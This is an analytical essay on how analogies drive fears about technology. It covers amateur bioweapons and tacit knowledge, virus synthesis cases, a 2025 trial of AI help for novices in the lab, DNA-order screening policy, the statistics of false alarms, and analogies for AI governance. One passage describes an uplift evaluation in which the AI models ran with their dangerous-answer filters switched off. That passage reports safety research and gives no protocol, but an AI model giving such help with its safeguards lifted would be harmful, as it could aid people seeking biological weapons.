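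The property borrowed from computing is that digital designs make skill unnecessary. Computing has this property because a computer carries out every instruction exactly. Once an expert has written a malicious program, anyone can copy it for free and run it without understanding it. Genomes can also be stored as files, and many were already public. If machines could turn such a file into a living thing, a beginner could use an expert's design the way a novice hacker uses an expert's program.

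The comparison holds only if something in biology does what the computer does. A DNA synthesiser does this for one step, turning a sequence on a screen into a molecule. People do most of the rest by hand, with living cells that don't behave the same way every time. This takes *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, political scientists at MIT, expected the need for it to shrink. In 2009 they described synthetic biology as including "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

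*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* observes that leading synthetic biologists advocated "de-skilling" while security officials feared it. Both groups assumed that biology was becoming easy to engineer. If the work still took years of practice, the field was less dangerous, but also less revolutionary than scientists were promising their funders. Neither group therefore had much reason to ask how much skill the work still required.

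### Five assumptions

Jefferson and her colleagues at King's College London called the prevailing story a set of five myths. They used "myth" to mean a misleading assumption that influences policy, and they did not deny that there was a threat.

| Assumption | Reply |
|---|---|
| Synthetic biology makes biology easy for anyone | Professional laboratories still struggled at every stage, and standard parts often failed when another laboratory used them |
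| Amateur biologists offer terrorists knowledge and tools | The amateurs who did advanced work were mostly trained biologists, and many shared laboratories had strict rules |
| Cheap DNA makes it easy to create dangerous viruses | The price had hardly fallen since 2008, and obtaining DNA is only the start of the work |
| Scientists could design radically new pathogens | In the experiments that caused most alarm, researchers had not designed the dangerous traits |
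| Terrorists want biological weapons that kill huge numbers | The confirmed attacks were small, and a dangerous microbe is not yet a weapon |

The researchers had spent years at meetings on synthetic biology and biosecurity, and they discussed a draft with 23 specialists at a one-day workshop. This is good evidence of what policymakers assumed, but weaker evidence of what a determined beginner could do. Workshop participants offered their own analogy with aircraft. Engineers build planes from thoroughly understood parts, yet an ordinary person can't build and fly one. The example shows that standard parts alone don't make skill unnecessary, but it doesn't show that biology will always need as much skill as it did in 2014.

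For the fifth reply, the researchers found only three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people. In 1984 the Rajneesh cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon to keep voters away from a local election. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but made nobody ill despite having money and a well-equipped laboratory. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected at least 22 Americans and killed five. The FBI later attributed the letters to an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, although some scientists doubt its case.

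Three cases are too few to estimate a risk, but they count against the more confident predictions. An official US commission warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that it was more likely to be biological than nuclear. No such biological attack took place.

### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Jefferson and colleagues divide it into three types. The first is knowledge that could be written down, but nobody has done so. The second is physical skill, such as measuring tiny amounts of liquid with a steady hand, which experienced members of one amateur group said had taken them weeks to learn. The third belongs to teams, in which specialists in different subjects together solve problems that none could solve alone.

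The main evidence that this matters for weapons comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who studied the American and Soviet weapons programmes. Going from a laboratory sample to large-scale production could take several years, even with experts available. Soviet scientists often spoiled one trait of a microbe when they improved another. They eventually succeeded with one bacterium but found a similar goal too difficult with four others. A lone beginner should have more trouble than these well-funded state programmes did.

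That inference has a weak point, since state programmes wanted large, reliable arsenals and an individual might settle for much less. Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, make this objection in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026). In their view, people have used "tacit knowledge" for everything from simple manual techniques, which take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, to diagnosing undocumented failures, which takes years to learn. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for beginners, but argue that some dangerous outcomes don't require it.

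Both sides cite iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer microbes. Jia and colleagues cite the 7,500 students who take part each year, some of them still at school, as proof that people pick up basic skills quickly. Jefferson and colleagues point out that the teams get a lot of help from senior scientists. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there was no time to master the basics. These observations are compatible because the students have teachers. The important question is whether anything else can replace a teacher for a would-be attacker working alone. Revill and Jefferson had already argued that information and communications technology was partly eroding tacit knowledge.

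### Poliovirus and horsepox

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook, New York, reported that it had made infectious poliovirus from the published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA, without using any natural virus. Three years later, American government scientists and their collaborators reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918. In a 2007 report, Venter's institute predicted that within ten years it might be easier to synthesise almost any disease-causing virus than to obtain it any other way.

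The next famous case was a synthesis of horsepox, published in January 2018 by Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta and Seth Lederman of the drug company Tonix. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that is not known to be a serious danger to people, and Tonix wanted it for a vaccine. Its genome is nearly thirty times as long as that of poliovirus. Critics objected that the paper would help anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. A World Health Organization advisory committee, which had heard about the work before publication, noted that it had not required exceptional skill, money or time.

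These case reports show that experts can recreate a virus from a digital sequence and purchased DNA. That part of the fear is justified, and locking up the remaining samples of a virus no longer guarantees that nobody else can have it. The progress from poliovirus to horsepox also shows that specialists' tools improved a great deal in sixteen years.

But the reports contain no evidence about beginners, because none took part. A laboratory that has worked on poxviruses for decades sets a high bar for "exceptional" skill, and work that is routine there may be impossible elsewhere. Vogel interviewed Wimmer's team and found that one crucial step relied on craft skill that the published protocols did not mention. Journals also seldom publish failures, so these papers do not show how often even trained people succeed. If de-skilling were under way, people with less and less experience would be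 succeeding at the same task, and testing for it requires watching inexperienced people try.

### From the 2018 framework to the 2025 report

The US National Academies changed the form of the debate in June 2018 with *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a report for the Defense Department. The committee rated about a dozen capabilities separately rather than asking whether synthetic biology as a whole was dangerous. For each, it considered how usable the technology was, how well the result would work as a weapon, what expertise and resources an attacker would need, and how well society could prevent or respond to an attack. It ranked re-creating known viruses among the greatest concerns and creating entirely new pathogens much lower.

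This was a clear improvement on the hacker comparison, which made one claim about skill for the whole field. When the evidence changes, a committee that rates expertise separately can revise that rating without changing the others. But the ratings were still based on expert judgment, not on experiments with beginners.

In March 2025 the Academies applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The committee concluded that AI tools could design fairly simple molecules, including toxins, but none could design a new virus from scratch, partly because the data to train such a tool did not exist. Someone would still have to make any design in a laboratory.

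Part of this assessment soon became outdated. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported making working viruses with genomes generated by an AI model. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the researchers had started from a known natural virus. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. Researchers were already testing the committee's other point, that someone has to do the physical work.

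### A trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such models could help a beginner do laboratory work, and earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer.

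*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks. Three of these modeled the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

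| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Forecast for the core tasks by experts and superforecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, although the forecasters had expected it to more than double the success rate. The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference was statistically significant only among regular attenders. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

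The trial can't show that AI was useless. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so it had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It would probably have detected a fivefold improvement on a typical task.

The results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than 90% of the participants failed the core tasks, even though the tasks were simpler than the real work and the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching. But five people completed the core tasks with only the internet. More than half of the internet group also learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

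### Clumsy hands or bad advice

AI helped beginners much more on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, and that in several tests they came close to experts or beat them. But in a test of long-form answers about virology, beginners with and without AI scored about the same. The obvious explanation for the difference between the studies is that AI supplies knowledge but not the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

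A reanalysis of the main trial suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. They found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, and that many of the others had followed wrong advice from the models. By the original count, 56 had planned the work correctly, which made it look as though most of them had failed at the bench. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

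The people who got a workable plan may also have been more careful, so we can't tell from the 41% how the others would have done with better advice. But the finding matters for predictions, because bad advice is easier to fix than poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better.

The age of the models is the trial's most serious limitation. Participants mainly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. All were more than a year out of date by the end of 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials of newer models as future work. Some more recent evidence on professionals comes from a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September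 2026). The report found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. That suggests the physical work still limits what AI can do, although professionals already have the skills a beginner would need to learn.

### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who wants to make a virus from a digital sequence needs the DNA, and most people have to buy it. Suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to the poliovirus synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and DNA companies used it voluntarily.

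Screening takes advantage of the main difference between biology and computing. A malicious program can reach a million people without passing through any company that checks it, but DNA has to be manufactured and delivered, so someone can refuse to supply it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call this an outstanding chokepoint. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and helped fund the 2025 trial. Screening is also useful whether or not beginners are becoming more capable, because experts need DNA too.

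The US government first made screening a condition of research funding in an April 2024 framework. A May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Companies previously vouched for their own screening systems, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test them. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

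The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is a serious gap if the feared attacker is a hobbyist in a garage. Some suppliers will probably screen everyone, but nothing requires them to, and careful companies have complained of losing business to careless ones. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market, but neither had passed by mid-November. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says one Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and require audits and adversarial tests. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

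Scientists cautiously welcomed the November policy, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford, who had once written of "the probable inability to control the distribution" of such technologies, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubted that NIST would get the money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins regarded screening as one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

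The American policy also does not apply abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

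### Wrong, early or averted?

Digital designs became plentiful and DNA became cheap, but skill remained necessary, contrary to what the hacker comparison implied. A cell culture does not carry out a design by itself the way a computer runs a program. This difference was visible in the 2000s, but the people who predicted garage bioweapons then overlooked it.

The original comparison may still prove right about the result, only early. If a beginner with a 2027 model can do what only a trained virologist could do in 2002, amateurs will have gained the ability that Tucker feared, though for a different reason. An AI model that answers questions and spots mistakes serves as a teacher, so the beginner either acquires the skill or relies on the model's judgment. A laboratory where robots carried out any instruction exactly would be much closer to the original comparison, because the user would need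 hardly any manual skill.

There is little evidence that precautions averted the harm. Voluntary screening may have discouraged some people, but there is no publicly known case of a refused order stopping someone who could otherwise have made a weapon. Few people seem to have tried, so the fear of a mass attack by amateurs is mostly untested.

The most useful next step would be to repeat the 2025 trial with current models and enough participants to detect a doubling in beginners' success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. They overestimated the effect of AI in 2025, so their figure is a rough guide at best, but it shows that they think much of the risk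 depends on things other than beginners' skill.

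## What the absence of a feared harm can prove

People who want to calm a new fear often point out that earlier fears did not come true. Nanotechnology and synthetic biology seem to support that argument, since experiments have confirmed only one of the eight main fears about them.

| Fear | Source | Borrowed property | Kind of evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotubes cause cancer | Asbestos | Long, durable fibres injure the lung and its lining | Animal experiments, a few worker studies | Borne out as a hazard for long, rigid tubes; risk to workers unknown |
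| The public revolts against nanotechnology or synthetic biology | GM crops | Public hostility | Surveys, opinion experiments | No revolt; refuted or averted, and polls can't show which |
| Grey goo escapes by accident | Bacteria | Uncontrolled spread | Calculations, design arguments | Refuted, as far as arguments can |
| Someone builds grey goo on purpose | Bacteria | Uncontrolled spread | Calculations, design arguments | Untested |
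| Engineered laboratory bacteria start an epidemic | Disease-causing microbes | Infection after an escape | Experiments on animals and volunteers | Refuted for the usual laboratory strain |
| Engineered yeast ruins wormwood growers | Synthetic indigo | Displacement by a cheaper substitute | Market prices | Untested |
| Amateurs make biological weapons | Computer hacking | Digital designs make skill unnecessary | Case reports, a trial with beginners | Skill still mattered in 2025; a mass attack is mostly untested |
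| Mirror bacteria overrun the living world | Invasive species | Spread without natural enemies | Studies of mirror molecules | Untested |

Seven of the eight feared harms have not happened, but the evidence refutes only two of those seven fears. Four others are wholly or mostly untested. The seventh was a public revolt, and nobody knows whether precautions prevented it or it was never going to happen. Citing all seven as evidence that "most scares fade" ignores these differences.

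### Which scares people remember

Eight cases is also a very small sample. Even if a researcher had drawn eight fears at random and none had come true, the share of all such fears that come true could still be as high as 31%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that none of the eight would. These eight are not a random sample, either. Most are well known because of a novel, a congressional hearing or a campaign, while fears that specialists quietly confirmed or ruled out left little record.

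Other lists give very different totals. The sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 health warnings that caused public controversy in the United States between 1948 and 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he judged 18 of them valid and 13 mistaken. He deliberately chose old cases because new knowledge had changed the verdict on many of them since an earlier researcher compiled the list in 1977.

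In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and checked each against later scientific reviews. Only four were false alarms. About a third were real risks, and in another third the science was still uncertain, so the critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

The figure of 4 in 88 doesn't measure how often fears are mistaken. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the fear and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the danger did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism doesn't count, even though large studies found no link, because no government restricted the vaccine. That rule suits their question, which was whether precaution leads to needless regulation. Measuring how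 often fears are wrong would require counting the vaccine claim and starting from a list of all fears, including those that nobody ever called false alarms.

One of the four genuine false alarms shows how selection can mislead experts too. In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and officials knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. The experts may have known only about new strains that spread widely, because a strain that infected a dozen people in 1850 and then died out would have left no record.

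### Hindsight and slow harms

Whether an old fear counts as borne out can depend on how the classifier words it. "Long, rigid nanotubes can cause cancer in animals" is borne out, "nanotubes will give workers mesothelioma" is untested, and "nanomaterials are the new asbestos" is wrong about most nanomaterials. People expressed the fear in all these ways, and a classifier who knows what happened can easily pick the version that fits. It would be fairer to fix the wording from documents written at the time, before looking up the outcome. The outcomes in the table may also reflect wording chosen in hindsight.

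The date of the review also matters. Rejeski's *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier* traces the worry about inhaling nanotubes to a 1992 letter in *Nature* by Gerald Coles, an industrial hygienist. In 1998, a news article in *Science* raised the question of whether nanotubes were the next asbestos, and several scientists played it down. The first strong evidence of harm in animals appeared in 2008. Anyone who reviewed old scares in 2007 could have listed this one as fifteen years old with little evidence to support it.

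It had little to show partly because governments had funded little research on it. Rejeski also cites an estimate that thoroughly testing just 190 nanomaterials then in production would take 34 to 53 years. If nobody is looking for harm, one would expect a decade with few reports of harm whether or not a material is dangerous.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. It also gives the rule that if none of *n* people suffers the harm, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the harm's frequency is about 3/*n*. The rule follows from the same reasoning as the 31% figure, since at a frequency of 3/*n* there is about a 5% chance of seeing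 no cases.

Suppose doctors had examined all 136 workers in the NanoExplore study and found no mesothelioma. The upper limit on their risk would be 3/136, or 2.2%, which is far from negligible for a deadly cancer. That limit would also cover only the years they had worked so far, too few for mesothelioma to appear. *Missing data as data* makes a related point about coverage. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from only 10% means much less.

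Counting scares also treats them as equal in size. If nine feared harms would each have cost a billion dollars and a tenth would cost a trillion, the fact that the nine never happened doesn't make it wise to ignore the tenth. The feared backlash against nanotechnology threatened sales and research budgets. The people who warned about mirror life could not rule out lethal infections across much of the living world, and marketing scares that came to nothing, however many, are no reason to worry less about such infections.

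### The inference in numbers

How much a quiet period should reassure anyone depends on how likely it would have been if the fear were sound. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the outcome, that a comparison is sound, meaning that the new technology really does share the borrowed property. Let *m* be the chance of seeing no harm by now even if it is sound. If an unsound comparison never leads to the harm, Bayes' rule gives the new chance that the comparison is sound:

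new chance = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

The inputs below are illustrations, not estimates for any real technology. Imagine 100 comparisons, of which 20 are sound, so *p* is 20%.

| Situation | *m* | Sound comparisons with no harm so far | Unsound comparisons | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is in use, and a sound comparison would have shown harm by now half the time | 0.5 | 10 | 80 | 10/90, about 11% |
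| The technology is in use, but precautions would have hidden the harm nine times in ten | 0.9 | 18 | 80 | 18/98, about 18% |
| Nobody has built the technology | 1 | 20 | 80 | 20/100, still 20% |

None of the three histories contains any visible harm. In the first, people have learned something useful, although an 11% chance is still high if the harm is serious. In the second they have learned very little, and in the third nothing. Someone who starts at 50% ends at about 33%, 47% and 50% respectively, so the starting point changes the figures but not their order.

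To bring the chance down from 20% to 1%, *m* would have to be about 0.04, meaning that if the comparison were sound, the harm would have appeared 96% of the time. Five quiet periods in a row, each with an even chance of exposing the harm, would be enough, but only if the periods are independent tests. For a cancer that takes decades to develop, the first ten years are hardly a test.

People who argue about an old scare are usually disagreeing about *m* without saying so. Someone who says "we've had nanotubes for thirty years" assumes that *m* is low, while someone who replies that few people have inhaled many nanotubes, and nobody has done so for very long, assumes that it is high. Records of production, exposure and medical checks could settle much of that disagreement.

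### When precautions remove the evidence

The second row of the calculation describes what people often call the *prevention paradox*. A precaution that works prevents the harm that would have justified it, so critics may later conclude that there was never any danger.

Hansen and Tickner describe a likely example. Meat producers add nitrites to bacon and ham, partly to prevent botulism. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. The US government did not ban nitrites, because a ban might have led to more botulism. In 1978 it required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after official monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines, and over about twenty years the nitrite left in cured meat fell to a fifth of its earlier level. Two critics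 then called the affair one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". The measurements show that exposure fell, but not how many cancers this prevented.

The paradox is easy to abuse, because anyone can credit a precaution with preventing a disaster that was never going to happen. One check is whether the precaution reached enough people to have made the difference. In 1976 only about 40 million of some 200 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine, and there was no epidemic among the rest, so vaccination is a poor explanation for the absence of an epidemic. The programme also did harm, including some deaths. No such check is available for the feared backlash against nanotechnology, which failed to appear, as Making Science Public put it, "despite of (or because of)" all the public engagement.

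### When a fear comes true

The opposite mistake is to treat a harm that occurred as proof that everyone who predicted it reasoned well. Tumours in rats support the argument that nanotubes are dangerous because they are long, stiff and durable, since that argument predicted which tubes would cause mesothelioma. The tumours do not support a comparison with asbestos made because both were fashionable industrial materials, since that comparison would have predicted the same harm from tangled tubes or harmless ones. They also do not justify a moratorium on all nanotechnology, most of which does not involve fibres.

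A fear can come true in a way that counts against the argument for it. If other laboratories confirm that tangled nanotubes cause lung tumours, people who said "nanotubes are dangerous" will have been right about those tubes too, but the comparison with asbestos gave them no reason to expect it. Garage bioweapons made with the help of AI would be similar. It matters why the harm happened, because different causes call for different precautions.

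Mazur's cases offer some help in judging a warning before the outcome is known. Valid warnings more often began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than as statements from officials or campaigners, and they were more likely to appear when the news was not already full of health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These are only tendencies, however. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, her warning about DDT, as a journalist rather than a working scientist, for readers who already had other scares in mind, yet Resources calls hers arguably the most important case in the rise of the environmental movement.

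### Imagined futures and present problems

If we can learn nothing from the fact that nobody has built a technology, some fears will stay open indefinitely. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that ethicists were spending too much time on such cases. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how people talking about the future start with an "if" and then drop it. They begin a sentence with a technology that might be possible ("if we could conquer ageing") and end it with a consequence that demands attention now ("then anyone who opposes the research is complicit in murder").

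His main objection is that ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to incredible futures have less for developments already under way. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) describes ethicists debating the privacy of thoughts that machines might someday read, while few of them discussed deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using for Parkinson's disease and which can alter a patient's mood and even personality. The paper adds that ethicists who debate a promised technology make the promise more credible, so its most visionary promoters are often the first to call for ethical debate.

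Defenders of speculation answer that some remote possibilities would be disruptive enough to deserve attention. Nordmann and Rip quote the editors of a book on nanoethics making this argument, and reply that the editors ignore what else the effort could have achieved. Both sides have a point, because whether the effort is better spent elsewhere depends on how likely and how large the harm is, and on how much early work could reduce it. A small chance of a very large harm may deserve some effort, but not if there is nothing useful to do yet. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation differently, drawing on environmental ethics to argue that it can bring out neglected values, reframe an issue and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Those benefits don't depend on the imagined technology ever arriving.

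A more serious difficulty is that someone has to decide which futures are incredible. One of Nordmann's examples came from the draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, the links might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann was right that the extrapolation was worth little. If the speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have reached the pace of conversation around 2013, but if it had kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, patients would have managed only about 22 letters a minute in 2020.

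Yet the forecast was fairly good. In 2023 two teams in California reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Nordmann can fairly say that these devices decode attempted movements of the mouth and throat rather than read thoughts. But an ethicist who had followed his advice and ignored fast communication through brain implants would have been unprepared for it. Nordmann's examples of the incredible also included Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human-level AI might arrive by 2050, which few people would now call incredible.

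Whether imagined futures crowd out present problems is partly a question of fact, and researchers have tested it for AI. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

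That is good evidence against the simplest version of Nordmann's worry, in which a person who thinks about one danger stops caring about another. It is weaker evidence about institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because a reader can add a worry without dropping another, while a funding agency has a fixed budget. When the Arizona centre ran short of money, it dropped environmental health and safety but kept its scenarios about brain chips. Even so, present harms can get too little attention for other reasons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people by fuelling hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT set off the investment, which then led to more concern about catastrophe.

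### How accurate were the forecasts?

Promises about technology deserve the same scrutiny as fears, and researchers have checked several large sets of predictions. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did hardly better than others. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason to be wary of arguments by analogy, since they are mostly about effects.

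*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports on 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. A forecaster's record in one field may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy in another. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the length of time ahead had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. It also examined how much interpretation a forecast needed before anything in it could be measured. This need for interpretation is a problem for the most famous prediction about nanotechnology.

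In 2000 a workshop report from the US National Science Foundation estimated that the world market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, later reported that the market had reached that size two years early. A Lux Research survey, which the foundation helped to fund, had put revenue from "nano-enabled" products at $339 billion in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013.

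The result depends on what counts as nanotechnology. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* had already explained how such totals get so large. If a $100 dose of a drug contained ten cents' worth of nanomaterial, forecasters counted the whole $100, and if a car had one nanoparticle-filled part, they counted the price of the whole car. The nanomaterials themselves made up less than 0.5% of Lux's projected total. Nanowerk (2010) welcomed another firm's narrower forecast of only about $26 billion in sales in 2015.

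Later estimates for the United States vary just as widely. *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023) reports a study, commissioned by the government's nanotechnology programme, that put the field's economic impact there at $67 billion to $83 billion in 2022. Including computer chips, whose features are now nanoscale, raised the estimate to between $268 billion and $297 billion. Lux had already put the US figure at $318 billion in 2013.

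Even on the generous definition, Lux's 2004 forecast of $2.6 trillion for 2014 did not do well. The revenue Lux later reported for 2013 was less than half that amount, and the National Research Council could not verify the basis for the forecast in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The foundation's forecast of $1 trillion can be judged a success or a failure because the forecasters did not specify in advance how to count.

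## Borrowing rules for AI from nuclear, genetic and nanotechnology policy

People also use comparisons with older technologies to propose rules. Someone might propose, for example, that an international agency inspect AI developers as inspectors now check nuclear plants. That proposal relies on the inspections working as well for AI as they have for nuclear plants, not on AI being able to do as much harm as nuclear weapons. AI could be as dangerous as a bomb and still be impossible to inspect, and a banking rule could suit AI companies even though bad loans and bad software do harm in different ways.

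Bartha's two conditions apply here with little change. The prior association is whatever made the institution work in its original setting, and the argument applies to AI only if AI shares that feature.

### Three reviews of the comparisons

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023).

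| Group | What the analogy describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Software, a brain, an alien |
| Operation | How AI works | An agent, an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids" |
| Relation | How people relate to AI | A tool, an animal, a legal person |
| Function | How people use AI | An adviser, a weapon, the new electricity |
| Impact | AI's unintended effects | A pollutant, a usurper of human decisions |

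Maas argues that such comparisons influence policy at five stages: what engineers build, which scholars study the effects, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers see their options, and how legislatures and courts respond. In one of his examples, from copyright law, artists who sued the makers of image generators called these systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Critics of the lawsuits preferred to compare the systems to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The two comparisons support different verdicts, and the choice between them depends partly on the technical question of whether the systems store copies.

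Maas says that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less tenuous or suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable for a loose image such as "the new electricity", but too lenient for the collage comparison, whose accuracy engineers can check. His list also records which comparisons people make, but not how often they use each one or how much difference it makes.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works, found by searching academic databases and the web, that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. They deal with four problems: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within a country. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different, but Hatz replies that many uses of the comparison do not need close similarity, and describes three.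 Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, and nuclear history contains warnings about what fails. The third use is as a precedent for ambitious proposals. Because statesmen once seriously discussed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work, people can propose something equally bold for AI without sounding absurd.

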